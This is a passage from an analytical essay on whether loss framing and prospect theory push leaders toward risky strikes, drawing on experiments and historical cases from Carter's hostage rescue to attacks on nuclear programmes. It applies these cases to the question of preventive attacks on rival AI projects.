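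That interpretation is open to doubt. According to the question, officials expected the extension to recover both the whole shortfall and the new money, so anyone who believed them had a good reason to support it. Support was also slightly lower when the shortfall was 200 million dollars (81 per cent) than when it was 50 million (86 per cent). If the legislators had been trying to make up for past losses, the larger shortfall should have increased their support.

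Jonathan Renshon's 2015 experiment with senior political and military officials is closer to international politics. He found that fear of losing status made people more inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action, but that feeling powerful protected them from this. A declining state might therefore find it harder to abandon a threat than a confident one. Still, the participants were deciding whether to continue something they had already begun, and a first attack on a rival's data centres is a new and much more dangerous step.

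### Advisers and groups

Few leaders would order a strike without consulting anyone. Advisers might notice when a leader is reacting to the wording of a briefing, or might cancel out one another's errors. Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022). In one of their three large experiments, individuals and groups faced a choice about saving lives, worded as either gains or losses.

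The groups were as susceptible to the wording as the individuals. Kertzer and his co-authors compared hierarchical groups with groups of equals, and neither structure significantly reduced the bias. More diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and marginally more likely to end in disagreement. The team found similar results in two other experiments. One tested people's tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it, and the other tested their readiness to see harmful acts as intentional.

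These results undermine the common objection that individual psychology stops mattering when several people have to agree, but they do not show how a national security council would behave. Its members have worked together for months or years, represent departments with different interests and have staff who can check their figures. Rewording a briefing might therefore have no effect on the council's decision, or the staff might adopt the new wording and repeat it in every later document.

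The task matters as much as the participants. It involved saving lives from a disease, which cannot retaliate, and the safe option was a programme that anyone could defend in public. A strike would kill people or risk killing them. Some leaders may see attacking as the gamble, while others may think that waiting gambles with the country's survival. For the latter, a preference for risk would favour restraint. An experiment on strikes would have to ask participants which option they considered riskier, as well as which they chose.

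How a group decides could also change the effect of framing. Suppose five ministers had the same tendencies as the legislators Sheffer and colleagues studied, and voted independently. The table shows how often they would choose the gamble.

| Who decides | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| A majority of five | 33% | 94% | 61 points |
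| All five must agree to gamble | 1% | 33% | 32 points |

Majority voting makes a group more predictable than its members, so it magnifies whatever most of them already prefer. Requiring every minister to approve the gamble makes gambling much rarer under both wordings. The groups that Kertzer and his co-authors studied were only about as biased as individuals, so they probably weren't just adding up independent votes. The first row applies to a president who can order a strike alone, however many advisers are present.

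*Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* reports an experiment on groups in a contest where each side can bluff. A side that pushes too far risks a substantial loss, but it gains a lot if the other side gives way. The researchers varied the payoffs, the size of the groups and the voting rules. The groups did not behave as the standard theory of a single rational player predicts, but they broadly fitted a model in which members share a common interest, differ slightly in what they privately want and vote sensibly given those differences. Depending on the payoffs, a voting rule can increase or reduce bluffing, and it can also change how aggressive a group is. A government might therefore strike more or less often than a single calculating leader would, for reasons unrelated to its members' feelings about losses.

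### Companies and trade disputes

Some evidence comes from decisions with real money at stake. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) cites an analysis of companies which found that most took more risk when they were losing money or missing their targets, and less when they were exceeding their targets. This suggests that the pattern can persist even when boards, accountants and committees are involved in decisions. But risky investments also fail more often, so some of these companies may have been doing badly because they took risks.

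In *Loss aversion and foreign policy resolve* (2013), Berejikian and Early studied government officials using 100 disputes that the United States began under Section 301 of its Trade Act. Section 301 lets the government investigate foreign trade practices it considers unfair and retaliate, typically with tariffs, if the other country doesn't change them. Washington therefore made threats it might have to carry out, and the outcomes affected industries and the officials' reputations.

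Berejikian and Early compared disputes in which the United States was trying to avoid a loss with disputes in which it was trying to gain something new. They found that American officials fought harder and held out longer to avoid losses than to make gains. Unlike the survey experiments, their study shows this difference in decisions that passed through a real bureaucracy.

Its bearing on war is limited, partly because it compares effort over losses with effort over gains, not with what expected value recommends. Officials can fight harder over losses than over gains without fighting harder than expected value recommends. Suppose a government with the 1992 attitudes to gains and losses could spend money to prevent a certain loss of 100. It would spend up to 100, the same limit that expected value sets. To win a gain of 100, it would spend only about 40 if it weighed the expense and the prize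 separately. It would therefore spend far more to prevent the loss than to win the gain, but it would depart from expected value only by spending too little on the gain.

The difference could also have a political cause. An exporter about to lose a foreign market knows how much is at stake and will complain loudly to Washington, whereas the companies that would benefit from a new market may not exist yet. Officials who cared only about keeping their jobs would then fight harder to prevent losses. The sample also contains only disputes that Washington chose to start, and it may have picked disputes differently when it hoped for a gain.

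Trade disputes also do not force governments to choose between a sure loss and a probable disaster, so the Section 301 evidence bears more on determination than on risk-taking. It gives some support to the idea that a government would persist with economic pressure or low-level sabotage to protect an AI lead, but it provides very little evidence about missile strikes, where persistence could end in a nuclear war.

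### Do most biases favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon place risk-seeking in losses within a larger argument. Reviewing several decades of psychological research, they noticed that almost all the biases it had uncovered would make leaders more suspicious, more aggressive or less willing to compromise. They ask readers to imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. In their view, the biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be. They discuss seven:

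- People overestimate their own abilities and their control over events.
- They blame an opponent's hostile acts on the opponent's character and underestimate the pressure of circumstances.
- They assume that others can see their good intentions.
- They value what they own more than what they could get in exchange, which makes concessions painful.
- They gamble to avoid a sure loss.
- They treat something as certain when it would happen only under a particular condition.
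- They undervalue a proposal if it comes from an adversary.

These could work together in an AI crisis. An American government that did not intend to attack China might assume Beijing knew this and do little to reassure it. Chinese leaders might meanwhile take a large American training run as proof that the United States wanted to dominate, when the laboratory was mainly trying to stay ahead of its commercial competitors.

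Only three of the seven biases concern losses or certainty: the reluctance to give up what one owns, the willingness to gamble on losses and the pseudocertainty effect. The other four affect what leaders believe about themselves or their opponents. A leader who overestimates the chance that a strike will work, or the rival's hostility, will strike more often even while following the expected-value rule exactly. Most biases could therefore favour hawks, as Kahneman and Renshon think, even if loss framing had little effect on decisions to strike.

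Johnson, McDermott and colleagues recruited players from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, for a war game in 2006. In each of six rounds, players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and they expected bonuses for winning. Most were too optimistic about how they would rank. Those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, although this link was significant only among men. The researchers did not manipulate confidence, so another trait could have caused both the optimism and the aggression. Even so, the game links overconfidence to attacks on other players, whereas the disease problem links losses only to a choice about public health.

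The thesis has several weaknesses, and Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge some of them. The experiments behind the seven biases did not involve conflict. Kahneman and Renshon noticed the pattern by chance while listing biases and have no deep explanation for it, so a different list might have leaned less towards hawks. They also deny that psychology could predict what a national leader will do, because "there is too much else going on".

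Some of the same biases can favour doves. Kahneman and Renshon concede that optimism may lead a government to expect too much from negotiations. Loss aversion makes people prefer the status quo, and Sheffer and colleagues found that legislators showed this preference more strongly than other people when a policy was presented as the existing one. A leader who regards peace as the existing policy would then need unusually good reasons to strike. But if the government has spent years threatening to attack under certain conditions, officials may come to see the threat as the existing policy and restraint as a departure from it.

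People overweight unlikely disasters, a bias that should also help doves but is not among the seven. Kahneman and Renshon mention it only in a note, as a reason people buy insurance. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, it could be the most important bias of all if leaders exaggerate the small chance of nuclear war rather than ignore it.

Kahneman and Renshon expect that leaders' willingness to gamble to avoid losses will mainly prolong conflicts. Their typical case is a government that is losing a war and fights on because surrender would make defeat certain and immediate. A state that has only fallen behind in AI is not at war, and its defeat is neither certain nor immediate. The argument applies better to what might happen after a first strike. If a cyberattack failed and the rival retaliated, the attacker's leaders might find it very hard to end the conflict.

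Pseudocertainty is more relevant to the first strike. Kahneman and Renshon give the example of Israeli hawks in the 1970s who opposed returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt because the territory would be valuable in another war. They gave too little weight to the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. Officials who plan for a world in which the rival already has AGI could make the same error if they count the advantages of early sabotage in that world but overlook the chance that sabotage would create an avoidable enemy.

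Johnson and Tierney (2019) argue more broadly in *Bad World* that bad news generally influences people more than good news, so states concentrate on threats and losses and pay less attention to opportunities. They reconcile this with the evidence of overconfidence by arguing that people are too negative about the outside world and too positive about themselves. Leaders may therefore exaggerate both a danger and their ability to deal with it. They recommend procedures that limit the damage, because they doubt that individuals can overcome a subconscious bias just by knowing about it.

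Politicians may not always exaggerate danger, however. The local politicians whom Vis and Stolwijk questioned gave lower odds of an earthquake or another natural disaster than the students did, and the researchers suggest that politicians may judge danger to be less likely. Natural disasters involve no opponent, though, and Johnson and Tierney's argument is strongest where an opponent's intentions are in doubt. Still, the result fits the worry that officials with no experience of superintelligence will dismiss its danger.

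## Leaders who took risks in crises, and the other explanations

Historical decisions had the real stakes that most experiments lack, but each leader chose only once, and nobody can find out what the same person would have done without the loss. Political scientists who apply prospect theory to these decisions have had to work out how a single choice could count as evidence for or against the theory.

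### Testing the theory on one decision

The main danger is circular reasoning. Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), illustrated it with Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait despite American threats. Saddam may have already come to see Kuwait as his, so that withdrawing would have been a loss. Or he may still have taken the situation before the invasion as his reference point, found it intolerable, and thought a war with the United States bearable. His refusal fits both accounts. Levy concludes that prospect theory explains nothing without independent evidence of the reference point.

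McDermott (1998), in *Risk-Taking in International Politics*, designed a procedure to meet this requirement and applied it to four decisions by American presidents. She first asks whether the president believed he had lost ground, using polls, votes in Congress, speeches, diaries and memoirs. She trusts a memoir most where it makes its author look bad. Next she lists the options he and his advisers considered and ranks them by risk. Then she checks whether presidents in the domain of losses took riskier options and those in the domain of gains took safer ones. She does not consider whether the policy succeeded.

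Presidents seldom write down probabilities, so McDermott ranks options by the spread of their possible results. Policy A is riskier than policy B if A's best result is better than B's and its worst result is worse. This method needs no numbers, but it can't rank the two policies by risk when A's best and worst results are both better than B's.

A risky choice is also not enough to show that loss framing influenced a leader. As McDermott accepts, prospect theory may add nothing to the explanation when the leader chose the option with the highest expected value.

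### Carter and the hostages, 1980

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and still held 53 hostages the following spring. Plenty of evidence suggests that President Carter saw himself as losing. By March he had fallen behind Ronald Reagan in the election polls for the first time and had just lost two primaries to Edward Kennedy. Sixty per cent of Americans thought he was too soft on Iran. European allies were reluctant to impose sanctions, and President Sadat of Egypt had warned him that passivity was damaging America's standing. On 1 April the most promising negotiation collapsed.

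Nine days later his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in a memo that unless something changed, "we must resign ourselves to the continued imprisonment of the hostages" through the summer or beyond. He presented waiting as a near-certain loss. The administration had considered five options, which McDermott describes roughly as follows.

| Option | Best plausible result | Worst plausible result |
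|---|---|---|
| Wait | Iran frees the hostages once its politics settle | Captivity drags on and Carter looks weak |
| Sanctions | Iran frees them, slowly | The captors retaliate against them |
| Rescue mission | The hostages come home at once, and American prestige recovers | Hostages and soldiers die, and the region turns on the United States |
| Mining Iran's harbours | Iran frees them, slowly | Military escalation, with Soviet involvement |
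| All-out attack | Public anger is satisfied | A regional war |

Estimates of the rescue's chances varied widely. Charles Beckwith, who went on to lead it, told the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the start of planning that the probability of success was zero. By mid-March Brzezinski thought it had a reasonably good chance, though probably with casualties. According to an alleged CIA report from that month, 60 per cent of the embassy hostages would probably be lost, and complete success was no more likely than complete failure. The agency's deputy director denied that the document was accurate. Carter was confident, and after the mission failed he wrote in his diary that it had had "every possibility of success".

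On 11 April 1980, Jimmy Carter approved a mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran. The plan needed six working helicopters, and only five of the eight that set out were fit to continue from the meeting point in the desert, so the Americans called it off. Eight American servicemen died when a helicopter hit a transport plane during the withdrawal. Iran released the hostages the following January.

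McDermott calls the decision a superb illustration of prospect theory, judging the rescue the riskiest of the five options and sanctions the better bet. The evidence that Carter faced losses is strong, but her judgements of the rescue and sanctions are both open to doubt. Carter's officials thought mining and all-out attack were riskier than the rescue. McDermott ranks them as less risky because neither could free the hostages directly, which made their best results poorer. But the worst result of a regional war was surely worse than that of a failed rescue, so by her own measure the rescue was neither more nor less risky than mining or attack.

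Her claim about expected value relies partly on hindsight. She points out that sanctions and negotiation eventually freed the hostages, but Carter could not have known that in April. If he believed the raid would probably work, it may have been the best option by his own estimates.

The disagreement between Carter's advisers is more informative. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw the same facts as Brzezinski, but he advised waiting and resigned over the decision. Vance judged the crisis by lives lost, and no hostage had died. He also remembered two earlier hostage crises that had ended safely without force. Brzezinski was concerned with national prestige and thought of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In McDermott's account, Carter sided against Vance, to whom he was usually closer, because Vance had adjusted to the new situation while Carter and Brzezinski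 had not.

But Vance also expected the raid to kill hostages even if it went well, and thought Iran would release them once its new parliament was working. Anyone with those beliefs would wait, whatever their reference point. The men who felt the loss most keenly were also the most optimistic about the raid, so we can't separate the influence of loss from that of optimism in this case.

Carter's choice suggests which risks appeal to a leader who has lost something. He rejected mining and bombing because they would not free the hostages, and chose a rescue mission, the only use of force that could reverse the loss.

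### Japan's decision for war, 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is closer to a preventive strike, and the records are unusually good. Levi and Whyte (1997), in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions*, analysed the content of transcripts of the leaders' deliberations before the war. Such transcripts are better evidence than memoirs because the speakers did not know how the war would end. The results were consistent with prospect theory, and these leaders were very different from the Western students in the early experiments.

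Japan faced a clear loss in 1941. After its troops moved into southern Indochina that July, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off the oil exports that supplied most of the country's oil. The navy's reserves would last perhaps two years. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to give up much of what it had won in four years of war in China. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would certainly decline without an operation and might die or recover with one. His comparison has almost exactly the same form as the laboratory question, a choice between a sure loss and a gamble.

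Japan's leaders did not think the odds were good. Nagano told the emperor in the summer that he was not certain Japan could win. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had predicted six months or a year of success but had no confidence in what would follow. The leaders hoped that quick conquests and a German victory in Europe would persuade the Americans to settle. They gave final approval for war on 1 December, and the fleet attacked six days later.

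Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is better evidence for loss framing than the hostage rescue, because the men who planned the war are on record doubting that Japan would win. In late November, the former prime minister Yonai Mitsumasa warned that Japan might plunge into sudden ruin by trying to escape gradual decline.

How far loss framing could have changed the decision depends on how bad the leaders thought decline would be. If they thought that defeat would be 1.5 times as bad as decline and that a successful war would restore their position, expected value would justify war when the chance of defeat was below 67 per cent. Prospect theory, on the 1992 estimates, predicts that they would fight at up to 83 per cent. If they thought defeat would be three times as bad, the two limits would be 33 and 38 per cent, and loss framing would hardly matter. Prime Minister Tojo feared that Japan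 would become a third-class nation if it did nothing, which suggests that he saw decline as nearly as bad as defeat, but his words are too imprecise to give a ratio.

### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

Haas (2001), in *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, tried to address the problem of expected value directly. He used American and Soviet records to reconstruct the benefits, drawbacks and chances of success that each leader saw in the main options before each major decision. He then used a game-theoretic model to work out what a leader who maximised expected utility would have done, and looked for where the leaders' actual decisions differed.

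Haas also used a more careful version of the theory than McDermott, who says that knowing whether leaders are in a domain of gains or losses is enough to predict their attitude to risk. Haas expects leaders to take excessive risks only when they are losing and the probabilities they attach to their main options are moderate to high, as the experiments would suggest. He found that the evidence supported prospect theory for the most important decisions of both the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and President Kennedy.

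Khrushchev was trying to reverse several losses. The United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and had stationed shorter-range ones in Turkey, and he feared that it would try again to overthrow his ally in Cuba. He decided to ship nuclear missiles to the island in secret. Kennedy had publicly warned in September that he would not tolerate offensive weapons there. When he saw photographs of the missile sites on 16 October, he had to choose between carrying out his threat and visibly abandoning it.

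In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy could live with the missiles, try private diplomacy, impose a naval blockade, order an air strike or invade. The air force told him it expected to destroy about 90 per cent of the missiles it had found, which left some that might be fired at American cities. He chose the blockade, and later promised in private to remove American missiles from Turkey. His aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even.

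Whether the blockade was a gamble depends on the alternative. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, an account of Kennedy's coercive diplomacy, contrasts it with the "quick, decisive" air strike that he put off because he believed Khrushchev was capable of retreating. Compared with that strike, the blockade was cautious, which counts against prospect theory. But Kennedy also knew that any public demand would put Khrushchev's prestige at stake and could leave both sides too committed to back down. Bargaining privately might therefore have been safer still, and next to that option the blockade looks like a gamble, as prospect theory would predict.

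The odds Sorensen reported are hard to reconcile with Kennedy's choice of a blockade under any theory. Suppose Kennedy counted living with the missiles as a certain loss and their removal as a full recovery. With a one-in-three chance of war, expected value favours the blockade only if war would be less than three times as bad as the missiles. Prospect theory raises that limit to about 3.3 times with the 1992 estimates and 3.9 with the 2025 averages. Hardly anyone would say that nuclear war was only four times as bad as Soviet missiles in Cuba. Either Kennedy did not believe those odds when he acted, or he did not think his own choice had created them.

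Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *'We Haven't Got But One More Day'*, give a reason to favour the second possibility. They model the crisis as a game of chicken played over several days, using figures from historical accounts, and find that the probability of nuclear war rose as high as 60 per cent. In brinkmanship, each side raises the danger a little to make the other give way, but in their account both sides lost control of the danger. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, also points to failures within the American and Soviet armed forces that could have started a war nobody intended. How dangerous the crisis became is therefore a poor measure of how much risk either leader was willing to take.

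### Eisenhower at Suez, 1956

McDermott chose Suez as a case of caution. In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the British- and French-controlled company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France saw this as a loss of property, oil security and international standing. In late October they joined Israel in attacking Egypt.

President Eisenhower refused to support his allies and used diplomatic and financial pressure to make them stop. McDermott places him in the domain of gains because he did not share the British and French idea of the status quo. He was popular, he was about to win a second term, and the canal did not belong to his country. He thought that an attack would probably turn the Arab countries against the West and help the Soviet Union, and that ships could keep using the canal under Egyptian management.

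The contrast fits prospect theory, but the difference in stakes would also produce it. Britain and France had more to gain from a successful attack than the United States did, so leaders who calculated expected value could have split the same way. Opposing two close allies during the Cold War was also not obviously a safe choice for the United States.

McDermott writes that the Europeans were also influenced by their belief that Nasser was a second Hitler. She connects this with the pseudocertainty effect, since leaders who treat such a comparison as certain will base their later judgements on it. Appeasement then looks certain to end in disaster, and war looks less harmful by comparison.

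### Other reasons to take the risk

In a commitment problem, a declining state fights because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint once the rival is stronger. This explains the timing of Japan's attack very well. In late 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as America's, and its planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. Japan was also running out of oil, so if it was going to fight, it had good reason to fight at once. Loss framing helps more to explain why Japan fought a country it doubted it could beat instead of conceding.

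A shift in power does not explain Carter's decision well, because Iran was not about to overtake the United States. Expected value can still explain his timing. Months of training had improved the rescue plan, the nights were getting shorter, and the failure of negotiations had made waiting look worse.

Overconfidence is a stronger rival explanation in Carter's case. Within a week of the embassy's capture, he wrote that he wanted a rescue to be "quick, incisive, surgical, no loss of American lives", and sure of success. He continued to believe that a rescue would free the hostages without alienating allies or inflaming the Islamic world, although Vance had warned him of both dangers.

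*Rationality at the Brink*, a 1978 article on the missile crisis, describes how such a belief could form. Leaders in a crisis want to avoid both humiliation and war, but any policy that helps with one makes the other more likely. In ambiguous circumstances they tend to suppress this conflict and persuade themselves that a single policy serves both aims. Kennedy's reasoning fits this pattern. Such a leader doesn't see the gamble, so he isn't preferring it to a sure loss. To distinguish loss framing from overconfidence, historians need the odds that leaders gave in private before the decision. Nagano's doubts favour loss framing, and Carter's diary favours overconfidence.

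Stress may also explain why leaders take risks in crises. In *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War*, Levi and Tetlock (1980) coded the complexity of leaders' statements to examine whether a crisis degrades their thinking. If stress caused the decision, the leaders' reasoning should have become simpler as war approached. Prospect theory does not predict this, because people in experiments prefer a gamble over a sure loss even when they are calm.

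Emotions could push leaders toward or away from risk, because anger tends to make dangers look smaller and fear makes them look larger. Carter told members of Congress that his natural inclination was to strike back and that the crisis made him "absolutely furious". Yet he rejected every option whose main purpose was punishment, so anger may have made him impatient without determining his choice of target. *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, a dissertation, argues that identity and emotion explain why such leaders start more conflicts. It illustrates this with four cases, including the missile crisis. Only two gave strong support, one of them the start of the Iran–Iraq War, so identity and emotion plausibly supplement loss framing as an explanation but can't yet replace it.

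A leader may also gamble to keep office. Suppose a president has a 20 per cent chance of re-election if he waits, 60 per cent if a raid succeeds and 10 per cent if it fails. If he cares only about winning, he should order the raid whenever its chance of success is above 20 per cent, even if it is a terrible bet for the country. He needs no bias to make this choice, because he will probably lose the election if he waits, and a failed raid lowers his chances by only 10 points while a successful one raises them by 40.

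Carter was in a similar position in April 1980. His chief of staff, Hamilton Jordan, hoped a successful rescue would show the president's critics that he could act. Brzezinski claimed that nobody ever discussed with him how the options would affect the election. Carter turned down mining the harbours, which would also have looked decisive, and this suggests that votes were not his only concern. But McDermott uses Carter's poor polls as evidence that he was in the domain of losses, so any decision that fits her account will also tend to fit the electoral explanation.

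### Are the reference points circular?

McDermott's evidence on Carter is not circular, because the polls and the memo predate the decision. Her treatment of other leaders is less secure, because she lets each leader's reference point depend on what that leader cared about, which is realistic but gives the analyst a lot of freedom. At the time of Suez, Eisenhower's closest allies had deceived him and Soviet troops were crushing a revolt in Hungary. If he had sent in the marines, a historian could easily have coded him as facing losses.

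She replies that expected-utility theory has similar problems, since economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and different analysts can model the same decision in contradictory ways. She also argues that when the whole country agrees things are going badly, the president probably agrees too. The first reply shows that expected-utility explanations can also be circular, but it doesn't make hers any less circular. The second works for Carter but not for leaders who keep their view of events to themselves. A better safeguard would be to have people code the records without knowing what the leader decided.

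The records can be misleading. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of the scholarship, early writings presented Kennedy as a hero who made the Soviets back down. His senior officials later wrote memoirs that still claimed victory, and Khrushchev's memoirs were self-serving. People who want to justify a risk have a reason to remember the alternative as a disaster.

### How risky is a decision without a scale?

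O'Neill's objection that political outcomes have no natural units applies strongly to these cases. McDermott avoids the need for units by comparing the best and worst results of each option, but this only shows which option had the wider spread, not that choosing it showed a taste for risk. Haas needs more than a ranking because he has to say which choice would have maximised expected utility. His judgment that a choice was too risky therefore depends on the values he assigns to outcomes such as humiliation and war.

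O'Neill offers a way to keep part of the argument. Analysts can compare two leaders without a common unit by matching success with success and failure with failure. The more risk-averse leader is the one who would require a higher chance of success before gambling. By this definition, McDermott could say that the British and French were more willing to take risks than Eisenhower, but not that they were risk-seeking in absolute terms.

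The same definition lets researchers compare one person at different times, which rules out differences of temperament. Carter refused to admit the exiled Shah of Iran for most of 1979, then let him in that October. McDermott attributes the change to Carter's shift from gains into losses. But by then Carter had also learned that the Shah was seriously ill, which strengthened the case for admitting him regardless of the reference point.

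Comparing leaders with one another cannot settle whether they would strike more often than expected value predicts. The comparison could show that a leader who has lost ground takes more risks than one who hasn't, but both might still be more cautious than expected value predicts.

### From the laboratory to the cabinet room

Levy reviewed many attempts to discredit the psychologists' experiments and concluded that the experiments had held up well, but that it was much more doubtful whether their results applied to international politics. In one such attempt, in 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding that people often choose one gamble yet put a higher price on another. They used real money and controlled for every economic explanation they could find, and the effect remained.

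Levy's reasons match the difficulties in the four cases. In the laboratory, one option is usually certain, the experimenter supplies the odds, the wording fixes the reference point and no opponent responds. Carter, Kennedy and the Japanese leaders had only risky options, guessed at the odds and faced adversaries whose reactions would decide the result. Levy also thinks it possible that how leaders set up a problem explains more about their decisions than how they then weigh the options, and prospect theory explains little about that first stage. Japan's leaders, for example, had largely made their decision once they agreed to rule out concessions in China.

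McDermott answers that experts show much the same biases as students, and the later studies of legislators partly support this. She also defends a modest version of the theory, in which domain and framing have a predictable but often subtle effect, and argues that a pattern across several cases is more persuasive than any single case. The four decisions she studies, two by each president, are too few to establish such a pattern. If each had an even chance of fitting the theory, all four would fit one time in sixteen.

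### Which decisions get studied

The cases are few, and they are not a fair sample, because historians and political scientists are drawn to dramatic gambles. McDermott deliberately included two decisions from the domain of gains among her four cases, but she says that all four first interested her because the president's behaviour seemed anomalous. O'Neill noticed in 1998 that people later regretted most of the supposedly risk-seeking choices in the literature. He suspected that writers were treating failure as proof of recklessness, and suggested that one might find a study of Kennedy's invasion at the Bay of Pigs but not of his blockade of Cuba. Haas's article on the missile crisis has since partly corrected this imbalance.

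Studying only leaders who gambled can be misleading. Suppose that leaders face losses in 80 crises out of 100, because crises usually begin when something has gone wrong. Suppose also that losses have no effect on behaviour, so a quarter of leaders gamble in either situation. That produces 20 gamblers who faced losses and 5 who didn't. A researcher who studied only the gamblers would find that 80 per cent had faced losses, and might take this as strong support for prospect theory. The researcher would see the mistake only after counting the 60 leaders who faced losses and held back. A fair test therefore has to start from a particular kind of threat and follow every government that faced it, including those that considered an attack and decided against it.

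## Decisions to attack or spare a nuclear programme

Rival nuclear programmes allow a fairer test of prospect theory than famous crises do, because researchers have tried to list the governments that held back as well as those that attacked. They are also the closest precedent for a rival's AGI. Leaders who discover a rival's nuclear programme expect it to produce a weapon that will make them weaker or less safe, and they usually have some years in which to sabotage it, bomb it or accept it.

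### How often governments attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons or seriously considered doing so. A state was more likely to do either if it had previously been in violent conflict with the target country, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policies differed widely. They argue that each of these makes a future bomb look more threatening. FORRT, which catalogues attempts to reproduce published studies, records that another team reanalysed the original data and got the same estimate for earlier conflict. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the judgements about which governments had seriously considered an attack.

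An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. It argued that states would accept serious consequences if the programme frightened them enough. The expected-value rule also predicts this behaviour, so it may not show that leaders are gambling to escape a loss. A leader can also consider an attack and then drop it for fear of retaliation, so the factors that lead governments to consider attacking may differ from those that lead them to follow through.

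Fuhrmann's later survey, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, allows a rough count of how often governments that considered a strike carried it out. It describes more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them in wars that had already begun. Only four came outside such a war: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998. On at least nine other occasions, a government seriously considered a strike and held back. India did so three times over Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, the Soviet Union twice, over South Africa and China, and the United States twice, over China and North Korea. Egypt also held back from attacking Israel in 1967, as did Pakistan from attacking India in 1984.

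By this count, governments carried out four of the thirteen attacks they seriously considered. Excluding the two American strikes of the 1990s on Iraq, which had already lost a war, the figure is two of eleven. The true rate may be lower still, because governments can hide abandoned plans much more easily than attacks they carried out. Fuhrmann's survey predates the 2025 attacks on Iran, which raise the rate a little.

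Covert attacks are much more common. An analysis in Lawfare counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, including covert ones. Assassination was the most frequent method, followed by air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and, more recently, drones. Delaney's ladder of strikes on AI projects ranks assassinating researchers as more severe than cyberattacks or sabotage, but governments trying to stop nuclear programmes have used assassination more often than either.

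### The United States and China, 1963–64

In the early 1960s American officials expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. One of President Kennedy's advisers remembered him thinking that a Chinese test might be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Bundy later dismissed the discussions of an attack as mere talk, but Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to show that the discussions had gone much further than that.

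In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who was usually hawkish, wrote in the covering memo that overt force was unrealistic. He warned that retaliation and escalation were likely if the United States acted alone, but that Soviet co-operation might make China give in quickly. Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman raise the matter in Moscow that July, but Khrushchev wasn't interested and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

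Kennedy kept looking for options, and in September he discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. He asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men to a place as remote as the nuclear complex at Baotou, and whether China would shoot the planes down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs. His questions suggest that there were risks he would not take to avoid a loss.

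Meanwhile, a State Department planner, Robert Johnson, was assessing what a Chinese bomb would change. American analysts were fairly sure that China would get one, with a first test most likely in 1964 or 1965. Johnson doubted that much harm would follow. American weapons would be able to reach China, but Chinese weapons would not be able to reach the United States, so he expected China's leaders to stay cautious and to use the bomb mainly for prestige. Kennedy had treated the bomb and the damage to America's position as a single event, which resembles the pseudocertainty effect. Johnson assessed them separately, so he could treat the bomb as nearly certain without expecting a disaster.

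Johnson's second study, in April 1964, examined the attack itself. American intelligence might not have found all the targets. A successful attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Johnson concluded that the threat was not serious enough to justify great political damage or high military risks. Robert Komer, on the White House staff, had already drawn the same lesson from the first study, telling Bundy that there was less incentive to attack if China was going to be cautious.

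Bundy was still attracted to force and thought the State Department was playing the issue down, but he now served Lyndon Johnson. On 15 September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than take unprovoked action alone, and Johnson agreed the same day. They left open the possibility of a joint operation with Moscow. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance for either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

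Prospect theory can explain President Johnson's restraint, because he was well ahead in an election as the candidate of peace and so had a lot to lose. But the documents mostly describe officials weighing the benefits of a strike against its risks. Robert Johnson's first study lowered the estimate of the harm a Chinese bomb would do, his second lowered the estimate of what a strike would achieve, and the Soviet refusal raised the expected risks. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have decided differently in September 1964.

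Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, had a very different, "convulsive" reaction to the test, and demanded attacks on the Chinese facilities before China could deliver its weapons. His hopes of reconquering the mainland had suffered a severe blow, so he had a loss to recover, as prospect theory requires. He also believed that his regime was China's first target, which is a good reason to want an attack even without loss framing.

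### Israel and Iraq, 1981

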